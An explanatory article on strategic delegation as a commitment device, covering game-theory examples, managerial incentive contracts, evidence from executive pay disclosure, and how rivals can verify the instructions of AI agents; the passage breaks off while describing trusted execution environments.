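# Delegating decisions to AI systems as a strategic commitment device

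## How handing over a choice can change what a rival does

Strategic delegation means that a principal, which can be a person, firm or state, gives a choice to a delegate in order to change how a rival behaves. The delegate can be a person, an institution or a computer program, and has either fixed instructions or incentives that differ from the principal's. It acts on behalf of the principal, who has to live with the result. Economists have studied the idea since the 1950s, first in bargaining and later in competition between large firms. It has come up again now that companies and governments can hand pricing, negotiation and parts of a military response to AI systems.

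In strategic delegation, the principal deliberately picks a delegate who would do something the principal would refuse to do, and can still benefit. Most delegation, by contrast, has nothing to do with rivals. People hire accountants because accountants are good at tax, and the ideal accountant does what the client would have done with more time and training.

### A game of Chicken

Two drivers, A and B, approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can yield or not yield. If both yield, they get 3 each. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither yields, they crash and both get 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

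| | B yields | B does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A does not yield | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A's best response is not to yield if B yields (4 beats 3), and to yield if B does not (2 beats 0). The same is true for B. So there are two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver yields and the other does not, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs.

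If the drivers have no way to settle who yields, the symmetrical solution is for both to act at random. If B yields with probability p, A expects 3p + 2(1 − p) from yielding and 4p from not yielding. These are equal when p is 2/3, so each driver yields with that probability. Each then expects 8/3, or about 2.67, and they crash one time in nine.

Now suppose A visibly hands the wheel to a program whose only instruction is not to yield, and A cannot take the wheel back. B gets 2 by yielding or 0 by crashing, so B yields and A gets 4.

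The program is a worse driver than A, because if B had stayed on course, the program would have crashed and left A with 0 instead of the 2 A would get by yielding. A gains because the program would not yield even then. If A had merely announced "I won't yield", B would have had no reason to believe it, because A would still do better by yielding if B ignored the announcement.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would hurt the actor. It calls the commitment credible if others believe the actor will follow through. By these definitions, the program is a credible commitment, while A's announcement is neither binding nor believable.

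A's commitment can work without being fully credible. Suppose B thinks the program will hold its course with probability h, and that otherwise A will retake the wheel and yield. Not yielding then gives B 4(1 − h), while yielding gives 3(1 − h) + 2h, so B should yield if h is above 1/3. A worse crash lowers this threshold. If a crash were worth −97 to B instead of 0, B should yield if h is above 1/100.

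B gets 2, down from 2.67 under random play. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the same situation between two people, one of whom commits through an AI assistant, and suggests that the other may experience it as coercion because their options have narrowed. It also raises the possibility of an "arms race" in such commitments. One might start in this game because B can install the same program. If both drivers use it, they meet on the bridge and both get 0.

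It is tempting to reply that sensible drivers would see this coming and leave the programs alone. But the decision to delegate is a game too. If both delegate they get 0 each, if one does they get 4 and 2, and if neither does they are back in the original game, worth 8/3 each. That is the same ranking of outcomes as before, so it's Chicken again, one step earlier. If the drivers decide simultaneously, the symmetrical solution has each of them delegating with probability 0.4. The average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.4 and the chance of a crash rises from one in nine to one in five. A device worth having for a driver who alone possesses it makes both drivers worse off when both can get it. (The symmetry matters here. A driver who can reliably delegate first, and be seen doing it, keeps the 4.)

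### Schelling's delegates

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic for human bargainers in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The seller won't be convinced if the buyer just says that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more", the board cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows all this. Then the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. The seller's only good defence is to have already made a binding commitment to a higher price, such as $19,000.

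An agent can create a commitment either by having fixed instructions or by having something of its own at stake. Schelling illustrates the second with car insurance. A private motorist's threat to sue over an accident is not very frightening, but an insurance company is more likely to follow through because it has to consider its reputation in future accidents.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) has a short section on delegation as a strategic move. In one example, a business that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency is no longer available to hear the debtors' pleas. In others, an extortionist hires thugs and sadists, and a government gives authority to a commander whose motives everyone knows. In each case, if the threat failed, the delegate would carry out a response that the principal might shrink from.

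The book supports this with an example game in which one player, Column, moves first and the other, Row, replies. Without delegation, Column gets 5 and Row gets 1, because Column can open aggressively and count on Row to accommodate. In a second version, Row irreversibly hands the reply to a third player, whose payoffs favour the same reply whatever Column does. Given that reply, Column gets 2 from opening aggressively and 3 from opening mildly, so Column opens mildly and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the third player's reward of 2, Row keeps 3, which is more than the 1 Row gets without delegating.

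### Four conditions

The program on the bridge and the agent with $16,000 depend on the same four things:

1. The delegate would act differently from the principal.
2. The rival can see this before acting.
3. The principal cannot quietly undo it.
4. The rival can still adjust.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a bargaining example that shows why a delegate needs to behave differently from the person who hires it. A proposer makes either a low offer, which leaves the responder $1 and the proposer $5, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer. If the responder openly hires a delegate who earns a fee only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, the proposer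 makes the high offer, and the responder gains as long as the delegate's total cost is less than $4. A delegate who earned the fee for accepting any offer would have the same incentives as the responder, so the proposer would still make the low offer and the responder would have paid the fee for no benefit.

The stubborn program can change B's behavior only if B knows about it. Suppose A installs it in secret. B still yields two times in three, so A's expected payoff is 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, the same as without the program, but crashes rise from one in nine to one in three. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility", which is literally true in this game.

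A commitment can be easier to undo than it looks. Schelling's house buyer might make a legally binding bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The seller is now negotiating with the third party instead of the buyer, and the third party may be just as willing to make a deal.

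The word "quietly" is there because a principal who can back out only slowly, publicly or at a loss is still partly bound. Being partly bound can even be better than being fully bound. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who can choose an AI delegate that is unable to cheat a partner. They find that a small chance of getting round the restriction can make the delegate more attractive to its user. Well-disposed partners keep responding to the restriction they can see, and the user occasionally gets the option to cheat back. This works only while bypasses are rare enough for those partners to keep cooperating, much as B keeps yielding while h stays above 1/3.

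The rival's freedom to adjust is the easiest of the four conditions to overlook. Schelling pictured two people bargaining by post, in a world where a signed offer is absolutely binding. If each signs an offer before the other's letter arrives, both are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale, even though either offer would have won had the other person been slower. A rival may also fail to understand the commitment, or a seller may be angry enough to keep the house out of spite. Even a rival who can adjust may not do so in a way that helps the principal. In Chicken, the best response to stubbornness is to give way, but in other games it is to be stubborn in return, so a tough delegate leaves the principal worse off.

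### People, institutions and programs

The three kinds of delegate meet these conditions to different degrees, mainly because different things hold them in place.

A human delegate acts differently from the principal because of different pay or a different temperament. Shareholders can create such a difference by tying a manager's bonus to something other than profit. This method is flexible, but a rival can bribe or persuade the delegate, and the principal can quickly rewrite the contract.

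When a choice is handed to an institution, the law makes the commitment binding. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, concluded that elected politicians now give power to independent regulators mainly to make their promises credible, because one legislature cannot bind the next. For example, a water company cannot dig up its pipes and leave, so once it has built them politicians are tempted to force its prices below cost, and a company that foresees this won't build. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions, taking over a job that had mostly belonged to cities. Majone reports that some economic historians argue the states did this to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investment. An investor is not a rival in the ordinary sense, but delegation changes its behaviour by the same logic.

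Programs are the newest kind of delegate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that anyone can commit in crude ways, by moving first, sinking costs or destroying some of their own options. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, let people delegate much more elaborate commitments, including ones that depend on what happens in the world. A simple program can't be influenced by bribes or career concerns, and it will keep executing the same instruction even in the middle of a disaster.

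For delegation to work as a commitment, the rival has to know what the program will do and that it is the program that will actually run. This is easy to establish for a one-line instruction but much harder for a large trained model. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä argues that if future systems resemble today's, they may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are, and that humans, who at least share an evolutionary history, could turn out to be more believable. The owner of the server can also usually replace the program in a minute, so automating a decision commits the owner only if something else prevents the replacement. This condition is often missing from loose discussions of AI as a ready-made commitment device.

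### Other reasons to automate

Principals also delegate for reasons other than commitment. Majone lists expertise, saving legislators' time and avoiding blame, and a firm buying software would add speed and lower costs. We can distinguish these reasons from commitment by asking whether the delegate would still be worth having if the rival's behaviour were fixed. An accountant would still be useful, but the program in Chicken would not, because A could do at least as well against any fixed behaviour by choosing the best response directly, so the program's value comes entirely from changing what B does.

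Two military cases in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* illustrate the difference between automating for speed and automating to deter an enemy. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it and decided to trust it. The usual reason for automating missile defence is that missiles arrive quickly, and that reason would hold even if no enemy knew about the automation. The Soviet system known as Dead Hand was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated. Its purpose was deterrence, so its value depended on what an enemy expected it to do.

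People often delegate for more than one reason. A collection agency ignores debtors' pleas, and it may also be cheaper than chasing debts in-house. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using these tactics deliberately or by accident. A shop might install pricing software to save on staff, then find that competitors have started treating its prices as immovable.

A principal's motive for delegating affects whether they want to keep a human override, meaning a person's power to stop or reverse the delegate's decision before it takes effect. A principal who delegates for skill or cost has good reason to keep one, as does a principal who delegates for speed, provided the override can work in time. For a principal who wants commitment, an override weakens the commitment, because a rival who knows about it can refuse to back down and wait for the human to step in.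 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, and that this increases the incentive to hand the decision to an AI system.

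## Managers paid to compete harder or softer than profit requires

Shareholders own most large companies, but managers run them. Economists have usually treated this as a problem for shareholders, since a manager may prefer an easy life or a larger company to higher profit. In the mid-1980s, a few economists noticed that owners can gain from a manager who doesn't maximise profit, for much the same reason that driver A gains from a program that won't yield.

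*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) gives a simple example. Firm A is thinking of entering a market that firm B has to itself. Entry pays only if B doesn't fight back. Once A is in, B makes more money by accommodating it than by fighting, so if B's managers care only about profit, A enters. But if B's managers would rather fight than share the market, and A knows this, A stays out and B keeps its monopoly without fighting. A firm whose managers don't aim to maximize profit can therefore earn more than one whose managers do.

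Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) study firms that already share a market. Whereas entry is all or nothing, a manager in such a market can be slightly more or slightly less aggressive than profit requires.

### Choosing a manager's incentives

The model has two stages. First, the owners of two firms simultaneously choose contracts for their managers, and everyone sees the contracts. Then the managers compete. Each manager maximises

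α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue,

where the owner has chosen the weight α. With α = 1 the manager cares only about profit, and with α = 0 only about sales. An owner can also set α above 1, which penalises the manager for sales. The owner always wants profit, and can use a fixed salary to adjust the manager's total pay, so the model ignores what the manager costs.

Since profit is revenue minus cost, the formula simplifies to revenue − α × cost. The manager therefore acts exactly like a profit-maximiser whose costs are α times the true ones. If a unit costs 20 to make and α is 0.5, the manager behaves as if it cost 10. Choosing a contract amounts to choosing what cost the manager will act on. (Vickers gave managers a bonus for output instead of revenue, but the effect is the same. With a true cost of 20, a bonus worth 16 a unit makes the manager act as if the cost were 4, and so does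 α = 0.2.)

### When firms choose quantities

Suppose two firms make an identical product and each decides how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 20 to make.

A manager who acts on a unit cost of k and expects the rival to produce q does best to produce (100 − k − q)/2. Solving this for both managers at once gives firm 1 an output of (100 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3, where k₁ and k₂ are the costs the two managers act on. If both managers maximise profit, they both act on a cost of 20, so each firm makes about 26.7 units, the price is about 46.7, and each firm earns about 711.

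Now suppose only the first owner can alter the manager's incentives. With k₂ fixed at 20, firm 1's true profit is 2(3600 − k₁²)/9, which is highest when k₁ is 0, so the owner's best choice is α = 0. The manager then ignores costs and makes 40 units. The rival cuts back to 20, the price settles at 40, and firm 1 earns 800 while firm 2 earns 400.

Firm 1 could not achieve this just by announcing that it will make 40 units. Once the rival had cut back to 20, a profit-maximising manager would make only 30 units and earn 900, and the rival can work that out in advance. The contract works because a manager who ignores costs wants to make 40. The result is the same as if firm 1 had set its output first and the rival had then responded.

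The second owner can do this too. Against a rival with α = 0, the second owner's best choice is α = 0.25, which raises that firm's profit from 400 to 450 and cuts the first firm's from 800 to 525. The first owner would then want to adjust. The first owner's best k₁ is (20 − k₂)/4, and the second owner's formula is symmetric, so each choice is the best response to the other only when both managers act on a cost of 4, which means α = 0.2. Each firm then makes 32 units, sells them at a price of 36, and earns 512.

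Both owners would be better off if neither had changed the contracts, but neither can gain by changing back alone. An owner who returned to α = 1 while the rival stayed at 0.2 would earn about 455. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by taking an action that leaves both worse off when both take it. Delegation is the better choice here whether or not the rival delegates, unlike in the delegation game at the bridge, where a driver who knows that the other has installed the program does better without one. Customers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

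The size of the distortion depends on the number of firms. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it would set α = 1. With ten firms instead of two in this example, the equilibrium α is about 0.64, because each firm has less effect on the others.

Fershtman and Judd also found that uncertainty about costs leads firms to give profit more weight in managers' contracts. Suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 10 or 30, independently of the other's, and the managers learn both costs after signing their contracts but before producing. The equilibrium α rises from 0.2 to about 0.42. A manager with a low α barely reacts to costs, which is wasteful when they vary, because the firm should produce much more when its costs are low. If the two firms' costs always move together, α rises only to 0.4.

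### When firms choose prices

Now suppose the products differ a little, so a firm keeps some of its customers if it charges slightly more than its rival. Each firm sells 100 − 2 × (its own price) + (the rival's price) units, and each unit still costs the firm 20. The managers set prices, which economists call Bertrand competition.

A manager who treats the unit cost as k does best to charge (100 + the rival's price + 2k)/4. If both managers maximise profit, each charges about 46.7 and each firm earns about 1,422.

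Here an owner wants a manager who is less aggressive. If only one owner delegates strategically, the best α is about 1.18. This puts a weight of 1.18 on profit and −0.18 on revenue, so the manager acts as if a unit cost nearly 24. That firm's price rises to about 48.6, and the rival's follows to about 47.1. The delegating firm earns 1,429, a gain of only about 6, while the rival earns 1,473 because it benefits from the other firm's higher price without raising its own as much. If both owners delegate, each again chooses an α of about 1.18, both prices are about 49.1, and each firm earns 1,481.

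| Profits | Neither owner delegates strategically | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | 711 each | 800 for the delegating firm, 400 for its rival | 512 each |
| Firms choose prices | 1,422 each | 1,429 for the delegating firm, 1,473 for its rival | 1,481 each |

Sklivas observed that delegation moves quantity-setting firms towards perfect competition and price-setting firms towards collusion. Both moves are partial in these examples. Delegation raises total output in the first market from about 53 to 64, while perfect competition would raise it to 80. In the second market, two colluding firms would charge 60 and earn 1,600 each, and delegation raises prices less than a fifth of the way to 60.

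### Strategic substitutes and complements

The results differ because rivals respond differently. If a firm makes one more unit in the quantity game, its rival's best response is to make half a unit less. If a firm raises its price by 1 in the price game, its rival's best response is to raise its own by 0.25. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, calls the first case strategic substitutes and the second strategic complements. Choices are substitutes if a firm's best response to a more aggressive rival is to be less aggressive, and complements if it is to be more aggressive. The paper shows that when firms sell in several markets, whether aggression in one market helps or hurts a firm in another depends partly on this distinction.

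A small departure from profit maximisation costs an owner very little, but the rival's response can be worth a lot. In the quantity game without delegation, firm 1 is already close to its best output, so making one extra unit would reduce its profit by only 1 if the rival did nothing. But the rival cuts its output by half a unit, which raises the price by 0.5 on everything firm 1 sells and is worth about 14. In the price game, raising its price by 1 would cost firm 1 about 2 if the rival did nothing. But the rival raises its own price by 0.25, which sends some customers back to firm 1 and is worth about 7. In each game, the owner gains by moving further from profit maximisation until the added cost equals the added benefit from the rival's response.

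An owner who mistakes one kind of market for the other can lose a lot. The contract with α = 0 raised the owner's profit from 711 to 800 in the quantity game. In the price game, it would make the manager charge 36, and the rival would respond by cutting its price to 44. The owner's profit would fall from 1,422 to 1,152. (The rival's would fall to 1,152 too.)

An owner has to know how the rival will respond before deciding whether to make a manager compete harder or softer, which is the main reason not to think of strategic delegation as simply a way to be tough. That response can be hard to predict because real markets can mix several kinds of competition. Firms can compete on price today with factories they sized years ago, and they can also compete on advertising and product design.

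### Does the answer depend on the contract?

The formula that mixes profit and revenue is convenient, but owners who could write any instructions they liked might get quite different results. Suppose each owner in the quantity game ordered the manager to make exactly 26.7 units, whatever the other firm did. Neither owner could then gain by choosing a different contract, because the rival's output would be fixed. Both firms would earn 711, the same as if nobody had delegated strategically. The prisoner's dilemma appears only because the profit-and-revenue contracts leave each manager free to react.

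One defence of the formula is that it resembles real pay plans, which commonly tie bonuses to a few accounting measures such as sales, earnings and cash flow. If owners can choose contracts of this kind, an outcome where both pay purely for profit isn't stable. In the quantity game, an owner facing a profit-maximising rival can earn 800 instead of 711 by paying for revenue, and this remains true when other contracts are also available.

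Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, examined contracts that also reward or penalise a manager for the rival's profit. They found that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether both managers set prices, both set quantities, or one sets a price and the other a quantity.

The demand from the price example can be used to check this. Each manager maximises the firm's own profit plus b times the rival's, and each owner chooses b for their manager. When managers set prices, both owners choose b = 1/3, which gives each manager some reason to protect the rival. Both choose b = −1/5 when managers set quantities in the same market, so each manager gains when the rival's profit falls. In both cases the price is 50 and each firm earns 1,500.

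The formula therefore greatly affects how far apart the two kinds of competition end up, but in this example it doesn't change the direction of the effect. Without delegation, the price-setting firms would earn 1,422 each and the quantity-setting firms 1,536, so delegation still raises the first pair's profits and lowers the second's.

The models also assume that the owner dictates the contract. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let owners and managers bargain over it. Depending on how much bargaining there is and how similar the products are, owners may prefer plain profit maximisation, whether the firms compete on price or on quantity. In that case, the prisoner's dilemma disappears. This seriously qualifies the earlier results, because chief executives do negotiate their pay.

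### Tests on executive pay

Early evidence is mixed on whether owners actually pay managers this way. In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Aggarwal and Samwick (1999) tried to explain why firms rarely appeared to pay managers for beating their rivals, even though this seems a sensible way to filter out luck that affects the whole industry. In their model, owners want to soften competition, so the best contract rewards a manager when the rival does well. They reported that firms in more competitive industries put more weight on rivals' performance relative to their own. This fits price competition, where the owners in the last example chose b = 1/3.

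Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000), tested a model in which the best contract either rewards or penalises managers for sales, depending on the market. The estimates did not show the predicted pattern of rewards and penalties. The effects of sales and profits on pay varied widely across firms and industries. Most firms rewarded managers for higher profit, which is compatible with the theory because a manager with α = 0.2 also gets more when profit rises.

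Both studies appeared before 2006, when American regulators first required listed companies to explain in detail how they set their top executives' pay. If rivals could not see the contracts, they could not respond to them, and owners had no strategic reason to distort them. Chopin's negative result is therefore less damaging to the theory, and Aggarwal and Samwick's positive result is harder to read as evidence of commitment.

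The 2006 rule made a better test possible. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, followed 866 firms from 2002 to 2009 and recorded whether their chief executives had any pay tied to sales targets. Bloomfield predicted that firms would add such pay once rivals could see it, but only where choices are strategic substitutes, and mostly if the firms were large enough to influence their rivals.

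In those industries, about 15% of firms had used revenue-based pay before the rule. Roughly another 10% adopted it for the first time in their first year of compliance. This adoption rate was over 15% among firms with above-median market shares and under 7% among the rest. Some firms had to comply a year later than others because of when their financial year ended, and their pay changed a year later too, so a general shift in pay fashions in 2006 can't easily explain the result. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries where choices are complements.

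Firms' behaviour also changed as the theory predicts. When a firm adopted revenue-based pay, its production costs rose by about 5%, which suggests that it was producing more. After the rule, in industries with strategic substitutes, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of such pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's own production costs. There was no sign of this response before the rule. The published version of the study, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (2021), adds that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower margins. That looks like the move from 711 to 512, in which owners all commit their firms to compete harder and customers benefit.

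The main alternative explanation is that owners use revenue targets to motivate managers, without considering competitors. If costs vary for reasons a manager can't control, it can make sense to reward sales and ignore costs. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2021), Bloomfield accepts that the need to motivate managers explains much of executive pay. But a disclosure rule shouldn't suddenly make costs less controllable, especially not only for large firms in certain industries. Bloomfield also found no significant change in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets, and no sign that the share of pay at risk had changed differently at the most influential firms than at others.

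The study is weaker in how it sorts industries into substitutes and complements, a task Bloomfield calls notoriously difficult. He tried three methods. The first used financial data to estimate how a rival's sales affected the return on a firm's own sales, the second used the importance of plant and equipment, and the third used spending on research and advertising. The last two measures were almost uncorrelated, so they probably don't share the same flaw, and the main results held under all three.

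*Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* found that managers' wealth depends more on performance when a firm's largest shareholders don't have large stakes in its competitors. This is another kind of evidence that owners think about rivals when they set pay. Strong incentives encourage managers to cut costs, which can lower prices across an industry, and that suits an investor who owns one firm more than an investor who owns several competitors. This explanation would work even if no rival ever saw a contract, so the finding isn't evidence of commitment.

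Bloomfield's study is the strongest evidence that firms use pay as a commitment device, but the effect it finds is modest. After the rule, around three quarters of firms in the industries that should have favoured revenue-based pay still had none for their chief executives, whereas in the simple model every owner uses it, with a weight of 0.8 on revenue. The data also record only whether a firm used such pay, so they can't show whether the weights were close to those predicted. The price-setting model predicts that owners will penalise managers for sales. Revenue-based pay didn't rise in industries where firms compete on price, but that is far from showing that owners there penalise sales.

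## Whether the rival can see the delegate's instructions

In Bloomfield's data, large firms adopted revenue-based pay once a disclosure rule let rivals see it. The timing makes sense, because in a market like the quantity game, a secret contract of this kind lowers the firm's profit. If firm 1's owner secretly pays the manager to ignore costs, the rival is unaware of this and still produces 26.7 units. Firm 1's manager produces 36.7, the price drops to 36.7, and firm 1 earns 611 instead of the 711 it would earn with a profit-maximising manager.

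Announcing the contract without showing it gives the rival no reason to cut its output, and neither does simply announcing that firm 1 will make 40 units.

### Secret contracts that still commit

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) concludes that a contract outsiders cannot see does not work as a commitment, in the sense that delegation leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged, meaning the outcomes in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. The models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas therefore depend heavily on rivals being able to see managers' contracts.

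Katz's negative result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing someone, such as getting them to work hard and sharing risk. The principal and the delegate must also have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms that the principal wrote only to manage the delegate can also commit the delegate against rivals.

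For example, suppose everyone in the industry knows that firm 1's owner can measure sales but not costs. The owner therefore pays the manager partly for sales, and the best available contract makes the manager act as if a unit cost 10 instead of 20. The rival never sees the contract but can guess its terms, so it makes only 23.3 units. Firm 1 makes 33.3 and earns 778, before subtracting the owner's losses from the measurement problem. The owner can't gain more by distorting the manager's incentives further, because the rival wouldn't see the change. Pricing software might commit a firm in the same way. If a small shop obviously has nobody who could adjust the software, its competitors can predict that the shop will use the default settings.

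### Threats that the delegate never has to carry out

Keeping the delegate's contract secret matters less when the rival moves first and the delegate replies. Koçkesen and Ok show this with their bargaining example, in which a low offer leaves the responder $1 and a high offer leaves $5. The proposer can see that the responder has hired a delegate, but can't see the contract. A tough contract pays the delegate only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, while a weak contract pays for accepting either. If the proposer thinks the contract is tough with probability t, the low offer is worth $5(1 − t) to the proposer on average, and the high offer is worth $1. The proposer therefore makes the high offer if t is above 4/5.

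In one equilibrium, the responder hires a tough delegate, the proposer makes the high offer and the delegate accepts it. The responder gains nothing by secretly switching to a weak contract, which would cost the same and bring in the same $5. In the quantity game, by contrast, the manager is always acting on the distorted incentives, so the owner is constantly tempted to remove them.

In another equilibrium, the proposer assumes that any delegate is probably weak, so the responder doesn't hire one. Koçkesen and Ok find this less plausible. A weak delegate would accept the same $1 that the responder could have accepted without paying for a delegate, so a proposer who meets a delegate should conclude that it is tough. They extend this reasoning to a large class of sequential games, provided that delegates are cheap enough and that nobody can renegotiate the contract partway through. For instance,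 if one firm sets its output before another, the second firm will generally gain from hiring a delegate with a secret contract.

This argument is weaker for AI agents, because people use them to save time as well as to gain an advantage. If more than a fifth of the responders who send an agent have told it to take any profitable deal, the proposer should make the low offer. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders with unobserved delegates got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegates to accept harsh offers. The experiment did not directly test Koçkesen and Ok's theory, since the responders could not choose to play in person.

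A cautious responder also has a reason to avoid the tough contract if it will stay secret, because it then never does better than the weak one and does worse if the proposer makes the low offer. Even a modest chance of being seen can change this. Suppose the proposer sees the contract with probability x and makes the low offer whenever it stays hidden. The tough contract then earns the responder 5x on average and the weak one earns 1, so the tough one is better if x is above 1/5. A proposer who understands this should make the high offer even without seeing the contract.

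Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that the benefit of a hidden delegate depends on the probability that the rival observes it, on whether the game can be repeated, and on whether the principal gives the delegate a pay scheme or a strategy to follow. An AI agent with a written prompt is closer to a delegate with a strategy.

### Commitments that the rival might misread

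A rival can misread even a visible commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the slightest chance of a misreading removes the advantage of committing first. In Bagwell's example, a leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses S or C. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
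| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose a leader and a follower each choose S or C, and the follower does best to copy the leader. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader plays S and gets 5, since playing C would get only 4. If the follower can't see it, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 4. The leader could be a principal, and S could mean installing a tough delegate.

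Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader were certain to play S, a follower who received a report of C would assume it was a mistake and play S anyway. The leader could then play C and get 6, so playing S for certain is not an equilibrium. Playing C for certain is an equilibrium, because the follower would ignore a report of S and play C, so a leader who switched to S would get only 3. If neither player randomises, this is the only equilibrium, even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

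Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell had no good reason to set aside random choices. If the leader plays S 99% of the time, a report of C is equally likely to be true or mistaken. The follower is then indifferent between the two replies and can answer a report of C with C about 51% of the time, which is just enough to stop the leader from playing C more often. The leader gets 4.99 on average and so keeps almost all of the advantage.

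The leader's advantage shrinks gradually as the report gets noisier. With a 10% error rate, the leader gets about 4.88. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that this kind of equilibrium lasts until the report's accuracy falls to 75%, where the leader still gets 4.5. However, the equilibrium worth 4 exists at every error rate, and with a 1% error rate there is another worth about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria selects the one close to 5.

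In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller 1998), students played a very similar game for money. With a 1% error rate, 19 of the 20 leaders played S in the fifth and last round. With a 10% error rate, only 7 of 20 played S in the first round, but 14 did in the fifth. In a separate ten-round session with the same 10% error rate, 3 of 11 leaders played S at the start and 9 of 11 did at the end. Leaders learned that followers mostly believed the reports, which made committing profitable. After a report of S, followers played C in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that they always would.

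The rival must also choose to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including price and quantity competition, even a small cost of observing the leader makes a commitment worth no more than a secret one. A follower who is confident about what the leader has done gains nothing by paying to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to commit. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. Occasional checks would also preserve that value in Bagwell's game. If the follower checks half the time and otherwise plays S, the leader averages 5 from either choice, so it can be an equilibrium for the leader to play S nearly always.

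### What an AI agent reveals about its instructions

In the students' game, the errors were random and everyone knew how common they were. But the owner of an AI agent often controls what the other side sees, which is a more serious problem than random errors. A leader who can freely write the report would report S whatever they had done, so the follower should ignore it.

A published policy is only a report of the delegate's instructions, and it can be false. A company might state that its purchasing agent never pays more than the list price, while privately telling the agent to go 10% higher if the seller walks away. The statement is credible if lying would expose the company to lawsuits or lose it customers, but then the commitment comes from the law or the company's reputation.

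A rival who knows which model the delegate runs on can learn something by studying how that model tends to behave. But the operator usually also gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the rival doesn't see. The operator can tell the same model to hold out for the last dollar in one negotiation and to close quickly in the next.

Agent identity cards have a similar gap. These are machine-readable descriptions that agents present to one another, for example under Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A) framework. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, point out that such schemes describe an agent's capabilities and attach credentials to its address, but rely on the agent's operator being honest. Nothing links the description to the computation that produced a particular message. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise notes that an agent can present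 valid identity credentials while running a compromised model.

Past behaviour is harder to fake, and it can be analysed statistically. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method for testing whether a service is using a particular system prompt. The tester puts the same questions to the model several times under each of two prompts, converts the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the two sets are on average. The tester then shuffles the answers between the sets to check whether a difference that large could easily arise by chance. The method requires a reference prompt for comparison, which a rival in a negotiation usually won't have.

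Past behaviour is an even less reliable guide when the commitment is a threat. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, tough and weak delegates both accept the high offer, so if rivals have always made that offer, a tough delegate has the same record as one that was bluffing. A rival could test the delegate with low offers, but each test risks losing a deal, and the owner may have changed the prompt since the last test.

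### Proving what an agent runs

A rival could ask for proof of the instructions instead of inferring them. One method uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer protected by its hardware. When a program loads there, the hardware computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs a statement linking that hash to a particular output. Anyone with the program's published code can compute its hash and check that it matches the signed one.

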